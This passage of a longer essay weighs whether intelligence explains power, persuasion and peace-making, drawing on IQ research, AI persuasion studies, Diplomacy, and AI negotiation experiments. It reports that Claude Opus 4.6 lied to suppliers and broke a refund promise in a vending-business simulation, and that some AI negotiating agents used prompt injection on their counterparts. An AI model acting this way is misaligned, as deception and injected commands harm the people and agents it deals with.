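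Aims and resources don't explain why the Wrights succeeded and Langley failed. Both wanted to fly, and Langley had more money. By 1903 the Wrights knew more about wings and control, but they had discovered most of this themselves, and doing so was a large part of building the aeroplane. The comparison between the research agents and the authors is less even, because the agents had six days and the authors had months. Another month might have helped the agents, but only if they had recognised that the work wasn't finished.

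## Winning success, influence and power

Unlike an engineer repairing pumps, a head of government has rivals who gain when she loses and who change their plans when they discover hers. Power is especially useful to win because it helps with getting everything else. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, we might therefore expect the most powerful people to be the most intelligent.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

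In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same reasoning, Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever. Patel considers this absurd. He grants that such people are competent and clever, but says nobody imagines a superintelligent machine as a more extreme Trump. He concludes that he had defined power rather than intelligence.

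Patel then considers a narrower definition, roughly skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in the mind. This is closer to what people mean by a clever machine, but the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are a misleading guide to power because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. He still expects AI to be very capable, and The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After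 AI's Next Leap* quotes his later prediction that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

The argument works against the loose definition that Patel started with, but it is much weaker against Legg and Hutter's, which averages over many environments and gives every agent the same means in each. Stalin succeeded in one environment. To compare him with a physicist by Legg and Hutter's definition, we would have to put both men, as unknowns, into hundreds of situations that mostly had nothing to do with the Soviet Communist Party, and nobody knows who would do better.

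Authority also explains what leaders can do in office better than how they got there. In 1922 Stalin became the party's General Secretary, which many of his colleagues considered an administrative job. It let him influence the appointment of local officials, who helped to choose the delegates to party congresses. Leon Trotsky, a far better speaker and writer, called him the party's outstanding mediocrity, but Trotsky had been expelled from the party by the end of 1927. Stalin had helped to choose the people who granted him his authority. Patel's narrower definition leaves out whatever skill this took.

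Yudkowsky had objected to such narrow definitions in a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*. He complained that people say success takes more than intelligence, as if charisma didn't come from the brain. He is right that charm, timing and knowing whom to trust are all cognitive. But the appetite for power and the willingness to take risks also come from the brain, and few people would call those intelligence, so two traits can both come from the brain without being one ability.

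A different reply is that machines could combine abilities that people have separately. A commenter on Patel's essay pointed out that a great physicist may be an idiot about social matters, while Trump has little idea of what physics and technology could do with the labour he commands. An AI might understand both, and thousands of copies of it could cooperate. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* attributes AI's power to the ease of copying it, its speed, its memory and its low running costs, which amplify even ordinary intelligence. This is a good reason not to infer from physicists' lack of power that clever machines would lack it too. However, it also supports Patel's distinction, since a candidate who could visit ten thousand homes at once would win more votes without being any cleverer.

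### Intelligence and careers

Ordinary people's careers are better evidence than dictators' careers because there are many more of them. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of longitudinal studies, which measure people's intelligence and see how they are doing years later. Intelligence correlated 0.56 with how much education people got, 0.43 with the status of their occupation and 0.20 with their income. The education figure comes from 59 samples of 84,828 people in total, according to a table in Strenze (2015).

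The correlations fall as success becomes less like an examination. Schools mostly set problems and mark the answers. Getting a good job also depends on impressing an employer, and pay depends on bargaining, luck and which industries happen to be growing. Some of the drop may be due to measurement, since a person's income can change much more from year to year than their education can. Overall, Strenze found that intelligence was a powerful predictor of success, but not overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' socioeconomic status.

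A correlation of 0.20 means that intelligence accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in income. Jay Zagorsky found a somewhat stronger link when he followed 7,403 Americans over 25 years. Macmillan gives the correlation between their intelligence scores and later income as 0.30. Zagorsky found no clear relationship between intelligence and wealth after allowing for other differences between people, so skill at earning money may not help someone keep it.

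Psychologists used to think that intelligence mattered more for job performance than recent estimates suggest. Strenze (2015) lists a correlation of 0.53 between intelligence and supervisors' ratings, from a 1984 review of 32,124 workers. Researchers adjust such figures upward because employers reject many low scorers, which lowers the correlation, just as university admissions do. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that these adjustments had been too large, because many studies had tested existing employees who weren't hired using the test, so their scores needed little correction. They estimated the correlation at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in a widely cited older estimate. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, predicted performance better, with a correlation of 0.42. In 2023, Sackett's group analysed only studies from this century and estimated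 the correlation between intelligence and performance at about 0.22.

### One person in a million

Suppose that ability and power correlate at 0.3, as intelligence and income do in Zagorsky's survey, and that both follow a bell curve. A standard deviation is a unit of spread that equals 15 points on an IQ scale. About one person in a million is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. The expected ability of someone at that threshold is only 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 121, which roughly one person in 13 exceeds.

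Ability varies around this expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95. A person with this much power therefore has about a 7 per cent chance of being below average in ability and about a 4 per cent chance of being among the cleverest one in a thousand.

In this example, someone with an IQ of 130 is still about 21 times as likely to reach that level of power as someone with an IQ of 100. But people with IQs of 115 or 120 far outnumber those with IQs of 150, and many of them have more of the other things that lead to power. So the most powerful people need not be the cleverest, even where cleverness helps. It is therefore unsurprising that physicists don't run the world, and we can infer little from this about how useful their intelligence would be to someone who wanted to. Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height,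 but he gives no figures.

Sweden has unusually good data on the intelligence of top earners, because for decades nearly all young men took an intelligence test when called up for military service. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose steeply with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

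The bell-curve example doesn't predict this, because in it average ability keeps rising with power, though slowly. Something else must matter more at the top. Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest social background and the way early success makes later success easier. Many of the cleverest men may also have preferred careers such as research, where even the best seldom earn as much as a successful banker. The test scores don't show who failed to get rich and who didn't try.

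Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of records to study all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians had higher intelligence scores than the people they represented. They also had higher leadership scores, which came from an interview with a psychologist at the time of the military test. The men were about 18 then and had no office or authority that could have influenced the ratings. Family connections can't be the whole explanation, because the differences remained when the researchers compared politicians with their own siblings. But Sweden is a stable democracy where parties choose most of their candidates, so the traits that help people get elected there may be of little use where politicians have to survive purges.

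### Practical intelligence

Robert Sternberg has tried to measure directly an ability that school-like tests miss, which he calls practical intelligence. He defines it as the ability to adapt to everyday surroundings, change them or choose better ones. Much of it depends on what he calls tacit knowledge, the knowledge that people need to succeed in a job but are not explicitly taught. To measure it, he and Richard Wagner described situations at work, such as a new manager trying to get ahead in a company, and listed possible responses. People rated how good each response was, and their score depended on how closely their ratings matched those of successful practitioners.

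In a 1990 study, 45 business executives took a test of tacit knowledge during a leadership course and then ran a simulated company. Their tacit knowledge correlated 0.61 with their performance in the simulation, compared with 0.38 for IQ. Sternberg and his colleagues have claimed, based on results like these, that practical intelligence predicts success at least as well as the general factor does.

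Linda Gottfredson, another American psychologist, published a long critique of that claim in 2003. The studies were few and mostly small, and many participants were executives or students at selective universities. Such people have already been selected for general ability over many years, so its correlation with their success was bound to look low. With only 45 executives, the gap between 0.61 and 0.38 could also be partly due to chance.

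Gottfredson is right that these studies can't show practical intelligence matters more than g. They do suggest that executives with similar IQs can differ considerably in how well they handle people and organisations. But agreeing with successful managers may mainly reflect having spent time with them. A test of what people already know about office politics doesn't show how quickly they could learn the politics of a hospital or an army.

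### Rationality as winning

Yudkowsky defines rationality, though not intelligence, as "systematized winning". He was criticizing people who defend a way of thinking as rational even though it predictably leaves them worse off. His main example was Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly infallible predictor offers you two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Many philosophers recommend taking both, because the money is already in place and your choice can't change it. But people who take only the closed box nearly always end up much richer. Yudkowsky therefore thinks any theory of rational choice that recommends taking both is mistaken.

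The word "systematized" in Yudkowsky's definition of rationality excludes luck. Someone who spends their savings on lottery tickets and hits the jackpot has won but was not rational. The definition also separates having an ability from using it well. A colleague who wins every argument in a meeting and then loses the vote may be very intelligent but have little of what Yudkowsky calls rationality.

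Winning against other people is a poor measure of how well someone thinks. If six equally rational candidates want one seat, five have to lose. Newcomb's problem has no rivals, since everyone who faces it can win the million dollars. In real contests, we can judge skill from results only if the contestants meet often and start from similar positions, as players do in a game.

### Strategy games

Machines first beat people at games. Deep Blue won at chess and AlphaGo at Go, games in which both players see the whole board. In 2019 Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, in which players hide their cards and bluff. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy online against people. Diplomacy's seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. They need allies to do well, and they negotiate in private before revealing their moves at the same time. Over 40 games,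 Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

Cicero was good evidence that a machine could win by negotiating, at least in short text messages between strangers. Diplomacy's rules gave every player the same aim and roughly comparable starting positions. That makes the game a fairer measure of ability than a career, but it also supports Patel's complaint about using games as a guide to politics, because no player begins with a loyal party, a famous name or control over who gets to play, as some politicians do.

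### AI and persuasion

Winning often means getting other people to agree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and people persuade, using four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

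| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points afterwards. During the coaching they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

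The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

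So the AI showed no sign of reading people better than the best debaters did. It had more arguments and could deliver them faster. Still, matching world-class debaters at human speed is impressive, and a campaign using such a system would have no reason to slow it down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

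These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The AI's average effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Nobody argued the other side in the experiments, whereas in a political contest a voter who hears 37 claims from one campaign may hear as many from its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople, or persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, might do better than the people they tested.

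### Running a shop

Running a business takes persuasion as well as planning, and the results are easy to measure in money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, haggle by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, while the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had managed about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Several stronger models have come out since then.

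Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It lied to suppliers about its other offers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. Both tactics helped its score, at least within a single simulated year. A real shopkeeper who did the same might lose customers and suppliers, so a good score may partly reflect behaviour that would fail over a longer period.

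Real customers were also harder to handle than simulated ones. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an earlier Claude model run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters wanted free things, had plenty of time and tried another approach when one failed.

Training could reduce this weakness. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, lists persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as important abilities for an AI that might not follow human intentions. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he says that models' strategic thinking will improve if developers give them tasks like running a company. A company's bank balance is as easy to check as the answer to a sum, so developers can repeat a simulated year thousands of times. But it is difficult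 to simulate rivals and customers as inventive as the reporters.

### From capability to power

Even a model that can persuade, plan and trade doesn't automatically have power over anyone. Humans facing superintelligent AI are often compared to gorillas facing humans, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the fate of gorillas to illustrate how intelligence brings power. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* criticises the comparison for leaving out the important step of explaining how a machine's abilities would become power over people who may oppose it.

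In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important question about AI's effects is who has power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans today have far more power than our ancestors did thousands of years ago because we have better technology, although our brains are much the same. On this view, a more capable AI can make the people who use it more powerful without becoming powerful itself. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

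They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against this prediction but don't refute it, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus.

Narayanan's case relies partly on how long technology takes to change the world. His interviewer in Persuasion (2026) recalled a Silicon Valley figure who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. But the interviewer objected that a change on the scale of electricity would hardly be normal, even if it took decades. The objection is fair, because slow progress gives people time to keep control but doesn't guarantee that they will.

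OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture whose author speaks only for himself, describes one way people might lose their authority. In its scenario, a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI to help them. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. Competition could then push other firms to do the same. This fits Patel's model of automated firms. It also answers the demand for a mechanism, because people would give up their authority voluntarily and no AI would need Stalin's talents to take it.

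The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about whether human control would cost firms more than it saves them. Waiting a day for a manager to approve a contract loses money if the AI is nearly always right, but is worthwhile if she stops it from giving away stock. Governments can also require firms to keep people in charge, which would reduce the advantage of handing control to AI.

### Winning from equal positions

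People can clearly be good at solving problems without winning. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, was also an outstanding builder, but Patel notes that he died in poverty. Winning without being good at solving problems is less common. Sweden's highest-earning men aren't its cleverest, but they still score well above average on a test made up of set problems. To show that such winners are common, we would need many more cases like Thorndike's nationally famous executive who couldn't pass freshman mathematics.

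Winning differs from solving problems because a good plan can become a bad one as soon as an opponent learns of it, while a correct proof stays correct whoever reads it. In rock-paper-scissors, no move is always best, and an opponent can exploit any habit. To do better than chance, a player has to predict what the opponent will do, which may depend on what the opponent expects. Cicero had a planning component that estimated what the other players would do and a language model that wrote its messages. The planning resembled the search that chess programs use, but Cicero also had to predict people and get them to cooperate. Those skills are better candidates for a separate ability than winning as a whole.

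Aims, knowledge and resources are seldom equal outside games. Bergman (2014) lists personality, the aspirations of children and their parents, and the opportunities in a society among the other important influences on careers. Someone with the ability to become rich may never have wanted to, while an heir may be rich without that ability. Comparing politicians with their siblings removes some differences in background, but siblings can still want very different things.

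The persuasion experiments came much closer to a fair comparison. The AI and the debaters had the same aim and argued about the same issues, and they tied once they also had the same number of words and the same time to write. No such experiment exists for power. Researchers would have to give a physicist and a politician the same party, budget and desire to win, then repeat the contest often enough to average out luck.

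## Making peace between people with different aims

In September 1978 the American president, Jimmy Carter, spent thirteen days at Camp David, his country retreat, with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967, and neither leader would accept a new border across the middle of it. But Egypt mainly wanted its land back, while Israel mainly wanted Egyptian tanks kept far away. In the end Egypt got all of Sinai and agreed to keep its army out of the part nearest Israel. The two countries signed a treaty in 1979, and more than forty years later they had not fought another war.

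Carter had to learn what each side wanted, find a trade, and maintain enough trust for the talks to continue. Sadat and Begin argued so bitterly in the first few days that he kept them apart and carried drafts between them. Each side also needed reasons to believe the other's promises. American aid and, later, international observers in Sinai helped provide them.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) similarly divides cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It illustrates commitment with two cars in heavy traffic. One driver wants to cross several lanes, and another would gladly make room for him if he kept moving and didn't settle in front of her. Both would benefit, but she won't make room unless she can believe that he will keep moving.

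### A trade and a victory

Suppose the two villages that claim the same pasture are arguing over its grazing and its well. Out of 100 points, village A values the grazing at 80 and the well at 20, while village B values the grazing at 20 and the well at 80.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both equally | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A takes the grazing and B the water | 80 | 80 | 160 |
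| A takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If we score A's negotiator on A's own gain, taking everything is best and splitting is worst. If we score a mediator on joint gain, the trade is best, and splitting is no better than letting A take everything. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash suggested multiplying the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would have without an agreement. If no agreement is worth nothing to either village, the products are 2,500 for splitting, 6,400 for trading and 0 for A's victory. Nash's score seems closest to what we want from a mediator. It also doesn't assume that a point is worth the same to both villages, because doubling all of B's numbers would double every product and leave the order unchanged.

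A good trade can make peace possible when a fair-looking compromise can't. If A expects to get 60 points by continuing to fight, it will refuse the equal split but accept the trade.

Somebody has to discover the trade, though, and each village has a reason to hide what it wants. Suppose A pretends to care about the water as much as the grazing, and demands half the water in return for giving up the other half. If B believes this and agrees, A gets 90 points and B gets 40. If only B bluffs, the scores are reversed. If both bluff, nobody notices that a trade is possible, and they split everything equally and get 50 each. Each village gains ten points by bluffing, whatever the other does, but both do much worse if they both bluff than if they are both honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mediator can sometimes avoid it by asking each side privately what it wants, provided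 that both trust her not to pass on the answers.

### Test scores and cooperation

People who meet repeatedly have another way out of the dilemma, because someone who cheats today may lose cooperation tomorrow. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested whether people with higher intelligence scores are better at using this way out. The experiments involved 792 people, mostly students at a British university. In the main version, participants took a reasoning test. The researchers then put high and low scorers in separate sessions, without telling them why, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma against a series of anonymous partners.

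In each round, both players got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so three more followed on average. A player who defected therefore gained 2 points at once but could lose 23 in each later round, or 69 on average, if the partner stopped cooperating.

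Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among the low scorers. Much of the difference came from low scorers who defected just after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people fail to apply a rule they know and can even state. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated about equally well.

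The high scorers weren't simply nicer. When the researchers asked participants whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was low in nearly all sessions, including the high scorers'. The payoffs help explain why. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, starting with cooperation is worthwhile if at least 16 per cent of partners are cooperators, but with a 50 per cent chance, at least 38 per cent must be.

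This is good evidence that one part of peace-making, keeping a profitable agreement going, draws on the same ability as solving set problems. But the players didn't have to find out what anyone wanted or think of a trade, because the rules stated every payoff. Even the low scorers were mostly university students, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with much lower scores.

The economist Garett Jones argues that a country's average test score matters far more for its prosperity than a person's own score matters for their income, partly because high scorers cooperate more. Many of the national averages behind this claim come from compilations by the psychologist Richard Lynn, and critics have shown that some of his samples were small or unrepresentative, especially in Africa. Prosperity can also raise scores through better health and schooling. These data are too poor to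 show that the laboratory result holds for countries.

### Groups that work well together

Good cooperation might also make a whole group intelligent. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave groups of two to five people tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The first factor explained 43 per cent of the variance in one study and 44 per cent in another, much like the general factor in individuals.

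This factor was only weakly related to the intelligence of a group's members. It correlated 0.15 with their average intelligence score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. It correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.26, with the members' average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on the factor. Motivation and cohesion didn't predict it.

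The negotiating task was apparently the one in which groups planned a shopping trip. In the first study, scores on it correlated 0.38 with the group's scores on visual puzzles but −0.06 with the average intelligence of its members. So negotiating was part of the positive manifold for groups, although the members' own test scores hardly predicted it. With only 40 groups, both figures are imprecise. The task also differed from a dispute between two villages, because the members of each group shared a score.

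Other researchers have disputed the group factor. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed six samples and concluded that the data didn't support it. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé suspected that many participants had been unmotivated. In one task they had ten minutes to list uses for a brick. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to the critique in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Riedl, Kim and colleagues later combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and found strong support for a single factor. How a group's members worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than their individual skills did.

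But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the team that had proposed the factor, and that most of the published studies left out of those 22 had reached different conclusions. Bates and Gupta (2016), for example, attributed around 80 per cent of the differences between groups to the intelligence of their members in *Smart groups of smart people*. In Rowe and colleagues' own study of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one, though 29 groups are too few to settle the matter.

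The finding most relevant to peace-making comes from a review by Graf-Drasch and others, which Rowe and colleagues cite. A single factor fitted only well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, while tasks that involved conflict, mixed motives or planning needed several factors. If this is right, a group's score on puzzles is a poor guide to how well it would settle a dispute, even if the group factor is real.

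### Reading other people's feelings

The eyes test measures a small part of what psychologists call emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) suggested adding emotional intelligence to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model as another broad ability, at the same level as fluid ability and visual processing. On this view, people with high emotional intelligence tend to do well on other mental tests, but those tests don't fully predict it. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) reached a similar conclusion using different tests on 830 people, so the result probably doesn't depend on one particular test.

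It is less clear how well the tests measure skill in dealing with people. Some only ask whether people agree with statements such as "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", and Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* objects that anyone can agree. It also reports growing evidence of flaws in even the best-known test that scores people's answers to problems about emotions.

The eyes test seems to measure more than skill with faces. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that the test predicted group performance as well when members worked together online as when they met face to face. People who can guess what others are thinking apparently use whatever clues they have, and such guessing is a large part of a mediator's work.

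### Language models as negotiators

Before 2020, AI research paid much less attention to cooperation than to the abilities of single systems. Dafoe and colleagues complained that even researchers who studied groups of agents, or people working with machines, often gave everyone the same goal, which removes the problems of trust and deception. Language models can now negotiate in ordinary sentences, so researchers can study those problems directly.

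*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The tenancy and the job involved several issues, so the agents could find trades like the one between grazing and water. The researchers separately scored how much each agent gained for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how quickly they agreed and what impression each left on the other.

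Agents instructed to be warm reached more agreements, and in the negotiations over several issues they gained more for themselves and for both sides together. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents gained less and dominant agents gained more. Both results can be true. For example, if a failed negotiation earns nothing, an agent that gets 60 points in nine negotiations out of ten averages 54, while one that gets 70 points in seven out of ten averages 49. A tough negotiator who judges his method only by the deals he closed will therefore overestimate how well it works.

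All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so none had more underlying ability than another. They differed in their instructions, which told them how to behave and sometimes taught them useful methods. Some instructions were hostile and had the agent use prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message so that the other model follows them. This can get a good price, but a person whose agent was manipulated this way is unlikely to keep to the terms once she finds out.

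*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiators with four language models. The models used few strategies and sometimes deceived the other side, and the better models didn't negotiate better. If that last result held generally, it would be important evidence that negotiating and solving problems are separate abilities, because the same models differ greatly on set problems. But four models is a very small sample, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

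### Shared resources and shared statements

An agreement over a pasture also has to stop each village from grazing too many animals. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested language models on a similar problem. Five copies of a model fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they left doubled each month up to that limit. They could each take ten tons a month indefinitely, but any of them could take more. Most models soon emptied the lake. Across this and similar resources, even the best model avoided collapse in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The researchers thought most of the models had failed to work out the long-term effects of what they took. The models did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did the same.

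But more reasoning doesn't always help. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, while OpenAI's o1 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did much worse. An agent that reasons can work out that cooperation will benefit it in the long run, but it can also work out that it would gain even more by letting others contribute instead.

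Mediation is different because the mediator has no share to protect. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early study of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a divisive British political question. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by simulated vote. After the members criticised it, the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

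This is a success at learning what people think and finding words that most of them accept. But the participants didn't have to give anything up or keep any promises when they agreed to a statement. Begin had to give up oilfields, airbases and settlements in Sinai, and the Habermas Machine was not tested on whether it could help someone do that.

### Ability or motive

On the last day at Camp David, Begin was ready to leave without an agreement. He had asked for signed photographs of the three leaders for his grandchildren, and Carter brought them to Begin's cabin, each with a grandchild's name written on it. Begin read the names aloud and was visibly moved. They talked about their grandchildren and about war, and the talks were soon making progress again. Carter may have acted purely out of kindness, but a manipulator who had learned the same things about Begin could have done the same.

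Most peace-making skills can also serve other ends. A mediator who knows that a village elder dreads looking weak can offer him a dignified way to back down, and an enemy can use the same knowledge to provoke him. The methods that make a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones, and that people can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others. Thorndike made much the same point when he remarked that a politician's gifts would suit either a confidence man or a parish priest.

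So making peace takes both skill and a desire for peace. The prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests that ability matters even when motives are similar, and a later experiment suggests that attitudes matter even when ability stays the same. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers had less trust in lower-scoring partners. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, disclosure led high scorers to try to force their preferred outcome when the difference in payoffs was small.

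### How far peace-making differs from winning

Jimmy Carter's loss to Ronald Reagan in 1980 is only weak evidence that winning and peace-making are separate abilities. Carter was an excellent mediator and lost 44 of the 50 states, but he had won the presidency four years earlier, and a bad economy and the hostage crisis in Iran hurt him badly. It is easier to find leaders who beat every rival without ever settling a quarrel fairly, but many of them had no wish to, so they may not have lacked the ability.

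It is also hard to find good peacemakers who are poor at set problems. Carter, for example, had trained as a naval engineer. Tests of emotional intelligence correlate with other mental tests, and people who scored low on a reasoning test had more trouble sustaining cooperation. The best evidence that peacemaking is a separate ability is that the average intelligence of a group's members barely predicted how well the group negotiated, but this result comes from one task and 40 groups.

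Making peace and winning rely on overlapping mechanisms, since both a mediator and a rival have to predict what other people will do. But a rival needs to hide information, while a mediator needs to persuade people that it is safe to reveal it. A campaign plan loses value when the opponent discovers it, whereas two villages can trade over grazing and water more easily when they know each other's real priorities. Earning trust is therefore the best candidate for a distinct skill, although successful swindlers have it too.

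Holding aims equal is the hardest of the three tests to pass, because winning and making peace have different aims by definition. Researchers could have the same people negotiate many times and pay them for their own gain half the time and for Nash's product of both sides' gains the other half. If the same people did best under both rules, winning and making peace would look like one ability put to two uses. The AI competition measured both kinds of gain, but its agents kept the same instructions throughout, so it can't show whether a dominant agent would have found good trades if told to.

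## Wisdom, wellbeing and living well

Experimenters can tell a negotiator what to aim for, but in most of life people have to choose their own aims. A minister may outmanoeuvre her rivals, reach the office she wanted and find that it makes her and her family miserable. Despite her skill at getting what she wanted, she was bad at deciding what to want. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, already treated these as different abilities.

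### Aristotle on cleverness and wisdom

Aristotle distinguished craft, cleverness and practical wisdom. Craft is the reasoned ability to make things, as an architect does, so it corresponds to building. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, noble or shameful. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what makes a whole life good.

Aristotle separated craft from practical wisdom by considering deliberate mistakes. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident, but someone who wrongs a friend on purpose has less practical wisdom than someone who does it by mistake. He also thought that young people could be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience of particular cases. In his example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome will do more for people's health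 than someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light.

Practical wisdom needs cleverness, since good aims achieve little without effective means. Aristotle argued that it also needs good character, because all reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is worth aiming at, and only a good person has the right view. Vice distorts this view, and someone corrupted by pleasure or pain no longer sees what he should aim at.

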